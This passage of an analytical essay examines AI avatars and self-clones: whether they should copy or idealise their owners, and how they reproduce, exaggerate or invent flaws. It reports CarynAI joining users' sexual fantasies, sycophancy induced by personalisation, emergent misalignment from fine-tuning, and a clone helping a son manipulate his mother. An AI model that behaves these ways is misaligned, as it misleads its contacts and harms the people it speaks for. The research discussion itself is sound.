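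The interviews were more favourable to the clone. Thirteen of the 20 learners found it the most motivating of the three systems, and one said it made them think "I could speak like this too". The same learner also felt timid on hearing how far the improved sentence was from the original. Others preferred the neutral voice, one because they disliked their own. Novelty may have contributed to the enthusiasm, and an hour is too short to see it wear off.

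The study didn't test whether anyone's English improved. Nine participants said the clone best supported learning, and nine said written corrections did. Participants also reported taking part less carefully with the clone than with written corrections (3.40 against 4.15), so a more enjoyable session may not teach more.

The improvement also had to be limited. When an early prototype converted a native speaker's speech to sound like the learner, people often found the result "too fluent" and had trouble recognising themselves. Fluency was the learner's ideal, in Higgins's terms, but the designers decided how it should sound. Park, Lee and colleagues settled on a near-standard English accent, and they acknowledge that this may promote a norm the learner didn't choose.

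AI Twin shows idealisation under favourable conditions. The learners knew what the system was doing, and the only listener was a program, so nobody could be misled about their English. If the same clone spoke for Robert in a meeting with a client in Seoul, the client might hire him, assuming he could hold such a conversation himself.

### Which self should an avatar show?

The argument for copying the owner's actual behaviour is that other people rely on the avatar to predict it. Allaire's employees try proposals on his avatar to learn how he will react. If the avatar is more encouraging than he is, he benefits from appearing kinder, but his employees waste time on proposals that he then rejects.

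The main difficulty is deciding which behaviour to copy. If Robert's avatar spoke to clients as he speaks to his foreman, it would reproduce real messages but misrepresent how he treats clients. A reasonable standard is what he would say to a given contact in a given situation. By that standard, some graciousness is accurate, because Robert is gracious to people he wants to impress.

The rival position is that an avatar is a form of self-presentation, and people are entitled to choose how they present themselves. Robert sometimes writes an angry email, waits an hour and sends a calmer one. The calmer email is as much his as the angry draft, and arguably more so, because he approved of it. On this view, an avatar that always writes the calmer version only saves him the hour. Park, Lee and colleagues similarly propose letting users specify which of their qualities to amplify.

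This is a convincing account of what Robert may say, but it leaves out what his contacts learn from how he says it. When he calms down before replying, his patience is evidence that he can control his temper. His avatar's patience takes him no effort and shows only that he would like to be patient, or that the base model is polite. A contact who can't tell his patience from the avatar's may expect self-control from Robert that he doesn't have.

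A compromise is to choose between the actual and idealised self according to the avatar's purpose. An avatar that is more patient than Robert does no harm if a client only wants a delivery date, but it does if she is deciding whether to work with him for a year. The weakness is that the two sides may have different purposes. Robert may want to win the contract while the client wants to find out what he is like, and the avatar's owner usually controls the settings.

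#### A job interview

Suppose Robert applies to manage a larger firm, and his avatar takes the first interview. Employers expect candidates to show their best side, so the avatar could choose his most impressive projects, as he would himself, but it shouldn't invent any. It is harder to decide how the avatar should respond when the interviewer interrupts or provokes it. A human candidate who stays calm shows some ability to stay calm at work. An idealised avatar would stay calm whatever Robert is like, and even an accurate one would only predict his behaviour, with the errors that the fidelity studies found.

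An avatar that copies Robert is better here than one that improves him, but neither serves the purpose of an interview. The purpose-based position is the most sensible. It would let the avatar handle his work history and availability, and have the employer meet Robert before judging his temperament.

#### A date

There is a strong case for accuracy when a dating service has two people's avatars talk to each other, because the aim is to predict whether their owners would get on. An idealised avatar would probably get its owner more dates, but the people who went on those dates would discover the difference only after spending time on them.

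The avatar could behave as Robert does on a first date. He wouldn't snap at a stranger, and people normally learn about each other's faults gradually. If the other side asks about his temper, the avatar could answer honestly. This would sometimes make it more honest than Robert, so it wouldn't strictly be a copy. But the service should probably require such honesty, because an avatar could mislead hundreds of people, while Robert can go on only a few dates a week.

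#### A vote

Hidalgo's proposed software agent would predict how its owner would vote. Suppose Robert votes against higher taxes but wishes he were more generous. The self-presentation argument has little force in a secret ballot, because he has no audience to impress. One could argue that the generous vote is more truly his because it reflects values he endorses, but in that case he can cast it himself or tell the agent to. If the agent casts it without asking, it is acting on a guess about who Robert would like to be, and he may prefer to keep generosity as an aspiration.

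Idealisation would also do more damage in voting than in the other cases, because errors in the same direction add up when votes are counted. Suppose 48% of 100,000 owners support a tax increase, and the avatars misrepresent one in 20 opponents as supporters. Support rises from 48,000 to 50,600 and the measure passes. If the avatars also misrepresented one in 20 supporters as opponents, the errors would nearly cancel and support would be 48,200. Avatars that share a base model are more likely to err in the same direction, as the mega-study's avatars did in being more willing than their owners to pay taxes for healthcare.

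The case for copying the owner is therefore strongest when the avatar votes, and the copy has to be accurate across the whole population as well as for each person. Hidalgo's proposal includes the option of an agent that asks its owner before each vote. This would catch errors only if people read the question and disagreed with the suggested answer, and many would probably just confirm it.

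## Does an avatar reproduce its owner's flaws and harmful traits?

Suppose Robert, the builder from the previous section, is rude in 5% of his replies to clients who pay late. An avatar that is rude in about 5% of such replies has copied the flaw. If it is rude in 15%, it has exaggerated the flaw, and if it is almost never rude, the base model has probably suppressed it. The avatar might also flirt with clients, which Robert never does. This new fault would come from the model, the company's instructions or the people talking to the avatar.

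An avatar can exaggerate some of its owner's traits and suppress others. The one in the Personal Imitation Game used more emojis than its owner but avoided arguments he would have had. Equal rates of a trait can also be misleading, because an avatar and its owner could both be rude in 5% of replies, but to different clients.

### Copied flaws

Some mental health professionals worry that an avatar would copy its owner's insecurities. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 professionals and six potential users to develop a framework for therapeutic self-clones. These would be chatbots that imitate how their owner thinks and talks, for the owner's use only. One clinical counsellor objected to a perfect copy: "You clone all of the insecurities." Others feared that people with a harsh inner voice would hear the same judgements from the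 clone and take them as confirmation.

The interviews lasted about an hour each. The researchers sorted the responses into 27 categories and built the framework from them. The framework recommends copying traits selectively and planning a way out of conversations that get stuck in a negative loop. It also warns against clones that are too positive to challenge their owners.

Shirvani and colleagues did not build a clone for this study, and all but one of the professionals they interviewed had little or no experience with AI tools. The professionals are good judges of how a harsh inner voice affects people, but the interviews can't show that a clone would reproduce one. The researchers treat their findings as hypotheses.

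The clearest measurements of copied flaws come from chess, where software can judge how bad a move is. *Maia* predicts the moves of human players at a given level. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes versions of it trained on individual players' games. Outside the opening, these personal models had an average perplexity of 1.95, compared with 2.15 for a general version. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely moves a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The personal models better predicted every type of move, including major blunders. Players evidently make some characteristic mistakes that a model can learn.

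An opponent could exploit a flaw that an avatar copies from its owner. *Mimetic Models* (2022) describes how someone preparing for a chess tournament could play against a model of their rival, or have a superhuman chess program search the model for weaknesses. A supplier could similarly try 200 price offers on Robert's avatar to find out when he gives in.

Researchers do not seem to have trained a model on one person's writing and measured whether it repeats that person's prejudices, hostility or false beliefs. The closest test for hostility used prompts instead of training. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 real users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models replied to the same posts that the users had replied to, and a classifier scored how toxic each reply was.

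About 5% of the users' own replies counted as toxic. The models produced few toxic replies when the prompt contained only a user's political leaning, but more when it contained the user's name, profile and 30 of their tweets. With that fuller prompt, Google's models exceeded the users' own rate. This is fairly good evidence that even a small sample of someone's writing can make a model's replies less polite than usual. The study didn't examine prejudice separately, and a toxicity score can't identify it, because people can express prejudice politely.

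### Exaggerated flaws

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each simulated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model reproduced a user's range of behaviour, its reply would be more toxic than all 30 tweets about one time in 31. Replies from Google's models instead clustered at the most toxic end of the ranking. Replies from most other models also tended to be more toxic than the user's typical tweet. The setting may explain some of this, since people are probably ruder when replying to provocative posts than in their usual tweets. But it can't explain why Google's models were toxic more often than the users were in their own replies to the same posts.

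Political style showed a similar pattern. About 13% of the users' tweets contained emojis and 4% contained hashtags, compared with over 49% for one Mistral model. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. It wrote neutral replies 71% of the time when given only a description of a politically neutral user, but 13% of the time when also given the user's tweets. So the tweets made the model less accurate for people without strong views, though they helped with partisans.

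The researchers suggest that models learn to give slogans and party labels too much weight because they are good predictors of the words around them, but they didn't test this directly. They also prompted the models for replies of no more than 100 characters, which leaves little room for anything except a slogan, and the tweets all came from a collection about the election. An avatar of someone who mostly writes about fishing would have other material to draw on. The study is still much better evidence than a few friends' complaints about emojis, because the exaggeration appeared across model families and more than a thousand real people.

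Avatars may also exaggerate their owners' false beliefs. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compares real and simulated survey respondents' susceptibility to misinformation. Real respondents' attitudes and social networks both helped predict what they believed and shared. The simulations overstated the role of attitudes and largely ignored the networks. An avatar of someone who distrusts scientists might therefore endorse a rumour that its owner rejected after talking to a friend.

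### Flaws that disappear

The mega-study by Peng and colleagues provides the strongest evidence of smoothing. Its avatars gave less varied, more rational and more respectable answers than their owners did, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Zhang and Ma's avatars did not reproduce several sunk-cost effects, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it. If Robert keeps putting money into a failing project, his avatar might usefully advise him to stop, but that answer would poorly predict what he does.

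Safety training is one likely cause. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters and used another model to score them, deducting points for each departure from the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not yet malicious. Models often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression, so a manipulative owner's avatar could be rude instead of manipulative.

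The characters were invented, and a model that is bad at playing manipulators may also be bad at judging them. The small difference between the first two groups suggests that models can reproduce ordinary faults in an otherwise decent character, which is the more relevant result for most owners.

Rare behaviour can also disappear for statistical reasons. *Otter* (2026) describes a chess model that systematically underpredicts blunders because its training favours the moves people usually make. Similarly, Robert is polite to late payers 95% of the time, so an avatar that always chose the most likely reply would always be polite to them. If it chose replies in proportion to their probability, it could be rude 5% of the time, as he is, but it might still be rude on the wrong occasions. This is compatible with the earlier chess result, because a personal model can predict someone's blunders better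 than a general model and still predict too few.

The form of the owner's data may partly explain why avatars exaggerate some flaws and lose others. The models that played villains worked from descriptions, and the mega-study's avatars from survey answers. The simulated X users became hostile only when the prompt included samples of their writing. But the avatar in the Personal Imitation Game had thousands of words of its owner's messages and was still too agreeable, so writing samples don't always preserve a flaw.

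### CarynAI and new faults

Caryn Marjorie, an American influencer with many male followers, released an avatar called CarynAI in May 2023. She expected it to talk to her fans much as she would. According to an article in The Conversation, fans paid $1 a minute and spent $70,000 in the first week. Many confided in the avatar, and users became increasingly sexually aggressive. CarynAI went along with them and also began sexual conversations, including with the article's writers. Marjorie said many of the chat logs were too frightening to talk about.

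After police arrested the chief executive of CarynAI's host company for attempted arson, Marjorie sold the rights to use her digital version to another firm, BanterAI. Its version was supposed to be friendly rather than romantic, but users again became aggressive. Marjorie was most disturbed that the avatar joined in when they described dark fantasies. She ended this version in early 2024, feeling she had lost control of it.

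Her account and the writers' chats are good evidence that the avatar behaved in ways she hadn't intended, but they don't establish why. The first company may have instructed CarynAI to be seductive, and it had a reason to keep users talking because it charged by the minute. The problem persisted in the second version, under a different company with a different aim, which suggests that users' behaviour also mattered.

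Bad company can make an agent behave worse. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) grouped the five most toxic simulated users with the least toxic one. The agents, including the mildest one, became significantly more toxic than they had been in the full population. People also get ruder in rude company, so the same change in an avatar isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is one if the owner would have left the conversation.

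CarynAI's readiness to join in also resembles a known fault of AI assistants. Marjorie could refuse a fan's fantasy, but a model trained to be helpful may treat it as a request. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that user profiles and stored memories made them agree too readily with the user's opinions, with performance falling by an average of 61.7% on the study's measure. The study tested personalised assistants, but an avatar that keeps notes on its contacts might develop the same habit.

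### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can introduce faults that aren't in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises a common explanation. A base model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and later training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who hands over unsafe code without a warning seems more like a malicious character than a competent assistant, so training on such code may move the model towards that character in general.

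*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in four open models. The harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting a single feature could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model to nearly normal behavior.

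*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also reduces the range of distinct characters a model can play. For an avatar, this would damage fidelity as well as safety, because the model would become worse at imitating any particular person.

None of these models were personal avatars. Researchers had usually trained them on deliberately harmful data, whereas an owner's archive is mostly harmless chat. Vetter and colleagues also found that training on documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, although training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. This is somewhat reassuring for avatars that learn from real messages. However, builders often turn those messages into pairs of a conversation and a reply, as Shi and colleagues did, which resembles the question-and-answer format. It isn't clear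 whether the artificial wording or the format caused the misalignment.

Other follow-ups have made the effect look less uniform. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards, so the choice of base model probably matters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. For example, controlling for response length largely removed the quick recovery that misaligned models had seemed to make after a little corrective training.

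*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models trained on 13 datasets and points out that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways. A builder therefore couldn't tell from one overall safety score what had gone wrong with an avatar.

Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also change how often a model produces toxic text. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) examined versions of a Llama model that outside developers had adapted. One adapted for German produced fewer toxic outputs than the original, and one adapted for Chinese chat produced more. The researchers couldn't see exactly how the developers had trained these versions, so the languages may not be the reason for the differences.

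A developer could check for such side effects by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on Robert's messages and another on those of a more even-tempered builder. Both avatars would then answer questions unrelated to either man, such as ones about medicine or computer security. If Robert's avatar gave more dangerous advice, his temper might have affected the substance of its answers as well as their tone.

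### One habit in thousands of conversations

An avatar can expose far more people to its owner's flaw, even if the flaw gets no worse. Robert might write to 20 late payers a month and be rude to one of them. If a large company licensed his avatar to chase 20,000, a perfect copy would be rude to about 1,000.

Avatars also lack some of the limits on a person's bad habits. Robert gets tired of arguing, sees that he has upset someone, and may be more careful with the next client. An avatar's conversations run separately, so a complaint in one has no effect on the others unless the system is designed to pass it on. Marjorie found out what CarynAI had been doing from the logs afterwards. Anyone who finds a weakness in an avatar can also exploit it repeatedly and share it with others.

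Scale makes some flaws easier to detect. Suppose a landlord offers viewings to 40% of applicants with familiar-sounding names and 35% of equally suitable applicants with foreign ones. With 20 applicants in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 15 percentage points, so nobody could identify the prejudice from the figures. If the landlord's avatar copied the prejudice and handled 5,000 applicants in each group, it would turn away 250 people whom it would have invited under familiar-sounding names. Chance would typically produce a gap of only about one point, so the five-point gap would be obvious to anyone who kept the records and looked for it.

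### Removing flaws without losing the person

Filtering the training data is the most direct remedy for copied flaws. Nudo and colleagues' results suggest that it could work, since their models became hostile when the prompt included people's tweets. But filters also remove harmless messages. In an archive of 10,000 messages, 500 of them hostile, a filter that catches 90% of the hostile messages but wrongly removes 5% of the rest would delete 450 hostile messages and 475 harmless ones. If those harmless messages were mostly blunt messages or jokes between friends, the avatar would be less recognisable.

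Filtering the training data also leaves a gap that the base model fills, probably with something polite, which would make an overly agreeable avatar worse. Filtering can do little about faults that weren't in the data, as with CarynAI if its sexual manner came from its users or its instructions.

Limiting an avatar's topics reduces fidelity less within the topics that remain. Robert's avatar could discuss delivery dates and invoices accurately without expressing any views on marriage. But the limits have to be enforceable. BanterAI had a friendlier aim, and users still pursued sexual fantasies with it. An instruction to stay on topic may also stop an avatar from disagreeing when its owner would.

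Having the owner review replies preserves fidelity best in principle, because the owner can recognise when a harsh reply is typical of them. But the owner of a busy avatar wouldn't have time to check every reply. Owners can also miss their own flaws. Robert, who rates his temper at 2 out of 5, might approve replies that his brother would stop. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting an avatar act alone only when little is at stake, and requiring human approval for financial commitments or legally binding decisions. This reduces the amount of reviewing, but an insult in a routine message would still be sent unchecked.

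The remaining option is to check each reply before it goes out and block the harmful ones. This can catch copied, exaggerated and new faults, and it leaves the owner's archive intact. Replacing a blocked reply with a kinder one gives the contact a false impression of Robert. If the avatar instead says that Robert will answer himself, the contact has to wait but isn't misled about him. This seems the best default, combined with topic limits where an avatar deals with strangers. Filtering is better reserved for material that nobody should hear from the avatar, such as threats or slurs aimed at contacts.

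None of this restores a flaw that the base model has removed. If Allaire's employees want to know which proposals would irritate him, an avatar that never gets irritated won't help them by imitating him. It could instead describe his likely reaction without insulting them, for example by warning that he would probably find the third page a waste of time.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

A filter needs a definition of what to remove. The classifier that Nudo and colleagues used counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the conversation, so whether a comment is toxic depends partly on who reads it. For example, "Told you twice. Thursday." might drive away a new client but wouldn't bother Robert's foreman.

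Robert can therefore reasonably decide that he doesn't want a gushing avatar, and a client can reasonably ask it to be gentler. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compares methods that adjust a model's output to each user's sensitivity to toxic language without retraining the model. These methods can work, but the paper warns that controls that are too loose could allow abuse, and ones that are too strict could suppress dialect or terms that a group uses for itself. An avatar could use such a method to be blunt with the foreman and milder with the client, much as Robert is.

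Dialect should be an easier case because it isn't a flaw, but software may treat it as one. A filter may score it as toxic, or the base model may correct it without being asked. In the self-clone interviews, one expert pointed out that a clone of someone's childhood self would seem inauthentic if it spoke fluent English and the child hadn't. Owners may want their avatars to use standard English with some contacts, as many people do when they write to a bank. This should be their choice, because a company that makes it for them removes part of how they speak, possibly without noticing.

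Unpopular opinions are the hardest of these cases because some are merely unfashionable, some are false and some lead people to treat others unfairly. If Robert opposes a popular tax, his avatar should say so when asked, and a company that edits this out misrepresents him. If he believes a common vaccine is dangerous, the avatar could report this as Robert's opinion without presenting it as medical advice. The owner's wishes count for less when the avatar makes decisions about other people. The landlord may think his preference for familiar names is good judgement, but the applicants he turns away have a stronger claim to decide whether his avatar should copy it.

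## How does an avatar affect its owner and the people who deal with it?

Few people have had an avatar speak for them for long, so much of the research on the effects of avatars asks people to imagine having one. Lee and colleagues (2023), at the University of British Columbia, showed 20 people eight invented scenarios involving AI clones and asked how they felt about them. In The Conversation, the researchers describe three risks from the answers: doppelgänger-phobia, identity fragmentation and living memories.

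Doppelgänger-phobia is the fear of one's own double. Study participants were uneasy about the clone itself and also worried that somebody could use it to exploit or replace them. Dongwook Yoon, one of the researchers, defined the term slightly differently to Dazed, as the negative reaction people have when they realise that clones can turn human identity into a commodity. Caryn Marjorie had reason to feel both the fear and this reaction, because she sold the rights to her digital version and then lost control of it.

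Identity fragmentation is a threat to someone's sense of being a single, unique person. If Robert's foreman can't tell Robert's messages from his avatar's, Robert may start to wonder how much of his manner is his own.

Living memories affect people who already know the owner. They may become too attached to the avatar, or it may misrepresent the owner and change how they think of them. In a minor example, the avatar in the Personal Imitation Game left a friend unsure whether its owner had ever been to New York. A son who often asks his mother's avatar for advice might years later remember some of its advice as hers.

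The 20 participants were reacting to imagined scenarios, so their answers show what people fear, but not how often those things happen or how much they would bother people after six months. Some owners would probably get used to having a double, while others might run into problems that no participant thought of.

### Growing into the avatar

A later study from the same university let some participants talk to working chatbots. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn, 14 as owners and 18 as contacts. The researchers showed the owners eight ideas for clones. One clone would comment on friends' posts and like them, another would introduce its owner to new people, and a third would turn down invitations without revealing that it was a clone.

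Six of the owners then supplied 100 messages each and recruited three friends. The researchers put each owner's messages into a prompt for GPT-4, and each friend chatted with the resulting clone for five minutes, knowing it was an AI. Afterwards, the owners read the conversations.

One finding was that owners expected to become more like their clones, partly because they wanted to improve themselves. An owner might read how the clone handled an awkward conversation, decide it did better than they would have, and copy it. One man said he would adopt only traits he already wanted to work on, which he saw as personal growth rather than a threat to his identity.

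The other reason was consistency with the clone. Contacts who are used to the clone will expect its owner to behave the same way, and the owner may feel pressure to do so. One participant wondered whether they would still be themselves or just "trying to be like" their clone.

An avatar that is more patient than its owner can make it harder for him to behave as he always has. Suppose Robert's avatar has sent a client 40 patient messages, and then she phones him on a bad day. He can act more patient than he feels, or he can be curt as usual and leave her thinking she has done something wrong. Without the avatar, she would have known what to expect.

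This might be good for Robert, who wants to be more patient. But part of the avatar's manner comes from the base model, and owners could end up imitating that too. Some of the clones in the study were much friendlier or more enthusiastic than their owners, and one friend compared the experience to being "catfished" (deceived by a fake online identity).

The feedback model from the section on building avatars can illustrate where this could lead. In that model, the owner's own messages eventually stopped the avatar's drift towards the base model's style. Suppose now that the owner also closes a tenth of the gap to the avatar at each update. If the owner's warmth starts at 0.5, the base model's default is 1 and the avatar writes half of the training text, then after ten updates the avatar is at 0.62 and the owner at 0.56. Both keep drifting until they reach 1, although the owner takes about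 50 updates to get halfway there.

A fidelity test would not show that the owner had become more like the avatar. After ten updates, the gap between them is 0.06, but it would have been 0.08 if the owner hadn't changed, so the avatar would look more accurate because of the owner's change.

The numbers are invented, and real owners are also influenced by their friends, colleagues and moods. Some might even react against the avatar, perhaps by being blunter to prove that they wrote a message themselves. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people improved their social skills by watching a virtual double, so some imitation is plausible. But in their own study they recorded what owners expected to do, and none of the owners had used a clone long enough to change. The owners were also all under 35, and six of the 14 rated themselves as AI experts.

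#### Who apologises

The owners agreed that if a clone said something inappropriate, they would take responsibility and sort it out with the contact themselves. They typically put some of the blame on the developers, but also blamed themselves for choosing to use a clone. In earlier research on AI-assisted messages, by contrast, people blamed the AI for part of what went wrong in a conversation. Liu and colleagues suggest that owners see a clone as an extension of themselves rather than a tool.

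Contacts were much less willing to raise a problem. They expected an awkward conversation, and most would bother only if the mistake was serious and the owner was a close friend. So owners may be ready to apologise for mistakes they never hear about. This also makes it harder for an avatar to learn from corrections, since contacts who notice its errors often won't report them.

### What owners gain from talking to themselves

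A self-clone avoids many of these problems because only its owner talks to it. Researchers have tested this use more carefully than most others, but the results are weaker than their summaries suggest.

*Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people would engage more with a mental health chatbot if it resembled them. The researchers recruited 180 adults with mild concerns for a single 30-minute session. Each participant first spent about eight minutes supporting an imaginary friend full of self-doubt, played by a chatbot. The researchers chose this exercise because people often give wiser advice to others than to themselves.

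For 120 participants, the researchers used this conversation to create a self-clone. It spoke as the participant's future self, who had already got through the current difficulty. Half of these clones mainly copied the participant's conversational style, while the other half also copied how the participant gave support, such as whether they tended to offer advice or sympathy. The remaining 60 participants talked to Sam, a counsellor chatbot that had no personal information about them except their name. These conversations lasted about nine minutes on average.

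On a questionnaire about emotional and cognitive engagement, people who talked to a self-clone averaged 22.4 points and those who talked to Sam averaged 23.4, which is not a significant difference. The study's abstract reports significantly higher engagement with self-clones, but this is true only of the 64 people who found their clone believable, who averaged about 25.2.

These averages imply that the other 56 people scored about 19.3, roughly four points below Sam's group. It seems that some people liked the experience of using a self-clone and the rest would have been better off with an ordinary chatbot.

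Even the favourable half of the result is hard to interpret. The researchers removed the unconvinced participants from the self-clone groups but kept everyone in Sam's group, whose average would also have risen without its least impressed members. The people who believed in their clone may simply have been people who tend to like chatbots, and participants with a more positive attitude to AI did report more engagement.

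Participants' comments suggest that some disbelieved the clone because they had a low opinion of themselves. One said of a wise and centred future self, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person." If this is common, self-clones may work worst for the people who most need a kinder inner voice. However, one participant reported being more honest with the clone than they had sometimes been with their therapist.

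Ten weeks later, 66 of the 120 people talked to their clones again. Their average engagement was 21.7, compared with 22.0 the first time, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the original scores. This is more convincing because the people who returned had not been unusually enthusiastic in the first session. But they had only one more conversation, and the study measured engagement rather than mental health. Engagement may keep people in a programme that helps them, but it may also just mean that the chatbot is pleasant to talk to.

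#### A conversation with an older self

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea for a different purpose, which was to strengthen how connected people feel to the person they will become (future self-continuity). Earlier studies have linked this connection to better financial decisions, health and academic performance.

The trial involved 92 American adults aged 18 to 40. Participants described their lives so far and what they hoped for in 30 years' time. For those who would meet a future self, software aged a photograph of them, and the language model Claude 4 wrote memories of the decades in between. For example, someone who hoped to teach biology in Boston might meet an older self who remembered helping a struggling student pass.

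The participants, split into four groups of 23, then each talked for seven to ten minutes. One group exchanged text messages with the future self, a second heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and a third also saw the aged face move as it spoke. The fourth, a control group, talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice and face.

The table gives the difference from the control group immediately afterwards, in points on the questionnaire, after adjusting for each person's starting score.

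| Measure | Text | Voice | Talking avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall future self-continuity | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vividness of the future self | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| Positive view of the future self | 0.79 | 0.99 | Not significant |

All three formats increased overall continuity, and none was significantly better than the others. With 23 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest advantage for the voice or face. But an experiment cited by Albrecht and colleagues gave a reason to expect the face to do worse, because people found AI avatars with their own face more uncanny than avatars with a stranger's. This is some laboratory support for doppelgänger-phobia. Text is cheaper and avoids this risk, so it seems the sensible default.

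The evidence for emotional benefits is weaker. Hope rose by about a third of a point in each of the three future-self groups, but after the researchers adjusted for starting scores and the number of comparisons, neither hope nor any measured emotion differed significantly between these groups and the control group. The results therefore don't fully support the abstract's claim that the future selves improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control.

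The trial also leaves open what caused the increase in continuity. The control chatbot didn't play a future self, so a vivid story about the participant's future might have worked as well if a stranger had told it. The trial also measured feelings a few minutes after the conversation, not behavior. Albrecht and colleagues describe earlier research in which bank customers who saw aged images of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. That result is encouraging, but it comes from images rather than conversations.

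A persuasive future self could also do harm. The more persuasive participants found the conversation, the more their sense of continuity tended to increase (a correlation of 0.39). This is fine if the older self encourages them to save, but a 25-year-old who dreams of opening a restaurant might borrow money after hearing an older self fondly remember its success. The researchers designed the model to present hopes as memories, and it has no basis for predicting whether the restaurant will succeed.

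### What contacts make of a possible avatar

The people who deal with an avatar didn't choose it, and some don't know whether they are dealing with one. In a field experiment at a company (Choudhury, 2024), employees tried to distinguish their chief executive's answers from those of an AI trained on his earlier communications. They correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, only somewhat better than guessing.

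Employees found answers less helpful when they thought the AI had written them, whether or not it had. An executive who answers every question himself could therefore still be rated as less helpful if his staff suspect the AI is writing his answers.

These ratings don't show whether employees marked an answer down because it seemed to come from an AI, or suspected an AI because the answer seemed too unhelpful to have come from their boss. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment on emails that is more informative, because the researchers told participants that an AI had helped with the writing. Participants then trusted the writers less. Liu and colleagues also describe a study in which people distrusted Airbnb profiles that they believed were AI-generated. The researchers called this the "replicant effect".

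One reason for the distrust may be that a message from an avatar takes its owner little effort, while the contact still has to read it and think of a reply. If Robert's avatar congratulates a friend on a new baby, the friend may spend time thanking Robert when he spent little or no time finding out about the baby. In *Social Media Clones*, at least ten of the 14 owners liked the idea of a clone that would make new connections or keep up with friends for them. At least six of the 18 contacts said they would be unhappy to be contacted this way, and one said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship.

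#### Impressions that pass to the owner

Contacts also form opinions of owners from their avatars, sometimes before any conversation. Several friends in the study said they would infer something about a person from the decision to use a clone. Their impressions ranged from "efficient" and "resourceful" to "busy" and "anti-social".

During the conversations, some friends deliberately avoided judging the owner by the clone. Others reasoned that the clone should give them a fair idea of the owner because it was based on the real person. They expected to rely on it most when they didn't know the owner well, which is also when they would be least able to spot a mistake.

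For example, a friend of one clone's owner asked the clone to name the worst film it had ever watched. It chose *The Room*, a popular answer online. The friend knew the owner had never seen the film and would have given a much more particular answer, and trusted the clone less from then on. A new acquaintance would have had no reason to doubt the answer, and might have confused the owner by bringing up *The Room* at their first meeting.

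Most people wanted their own avatar to show only their good side, but wanted other people's avatars to show what those people were really like. Owners' preferences are therefore a poor guide to how avatars should behave, since owners would object if someone else's avatar hid that person's faults from them.

The study's contacts were all friends of the owners, so what they said about strangers and colleagues was partly speculation. The clones were also basic, based on only 100 messages. Better clones might avoid some of the obvious mistakes, but they would also make the remaining ones more believable.

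### Learning about the owner through the avatar

In dating, people who deal with an avatar want to learn as much as possible about its owner. MIT Media Lab's *Data-Driven AI Avatars for Valuation in Dating Scenarios* describes a pilot that built avatars from volunteers' ChatGPT memories, LinkedIn activity, media consumption and smartphone use. Each avatar had a 3D figure and a clone of the volunteer's voice. Participants compared the avatar with a conventional dating profile and with a dashboard describing the same person's personality and lifestyle.

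Both the avatar and the dashboard helped people form more accurate impressions of personality than the conventional profile did. The avatar created a stronger emotional connection but raised doubts about authenticity and trust. The dashboard offered deeper psychological insight but took more effort to understand. The project's summary doesn't include a sample size or scores, so we can't tell how large these differences were or whether they would appear again.

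A more accurate impression would be useful before a date. The emotional connection is harder to assess, because it forms without the owner present. Someone who has spent an evening with the avatar may feel that they already know its owner, even though the two have never met. Participants in *Social Media Clones* raised the same concern about friendships, and one thought that clones could encourage "stalker tendencies", since people could learn about the owner without the owner knowing.

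A contact can also use an avatar to learn how to influence its owner. Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist, had a clone that advised her son while she travelled for work. Landymore reports that she had given it screenshots of their text messages and documents setting out her values and the family's rules. Her son asked it how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. The reply began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." Baldeo realised afterwards that she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning", though she also thought it was a clever use of the clone.

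This is one family's anecdote, and plenty of 15-year-olds could have come up with the same argument unaided. It still matters that an avatar lets contacts rehearse a request as often as they like, while the owner hears only the version that worked best on the avatar. One owner in *Social Media Clones* worried that strangers could use a clone this way for manipulation or fraud.

Testing a proposal on someone's avatar isn't always an abuse. Allaire encourages his employees to do it because he would rather see the improved version. Whether it is an abuse depends on whether the owner wants people to know what persuades him. Robert, for example, wouldn't want a supplier to test price offers on his avatar.

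### What disclosure can and can't fix
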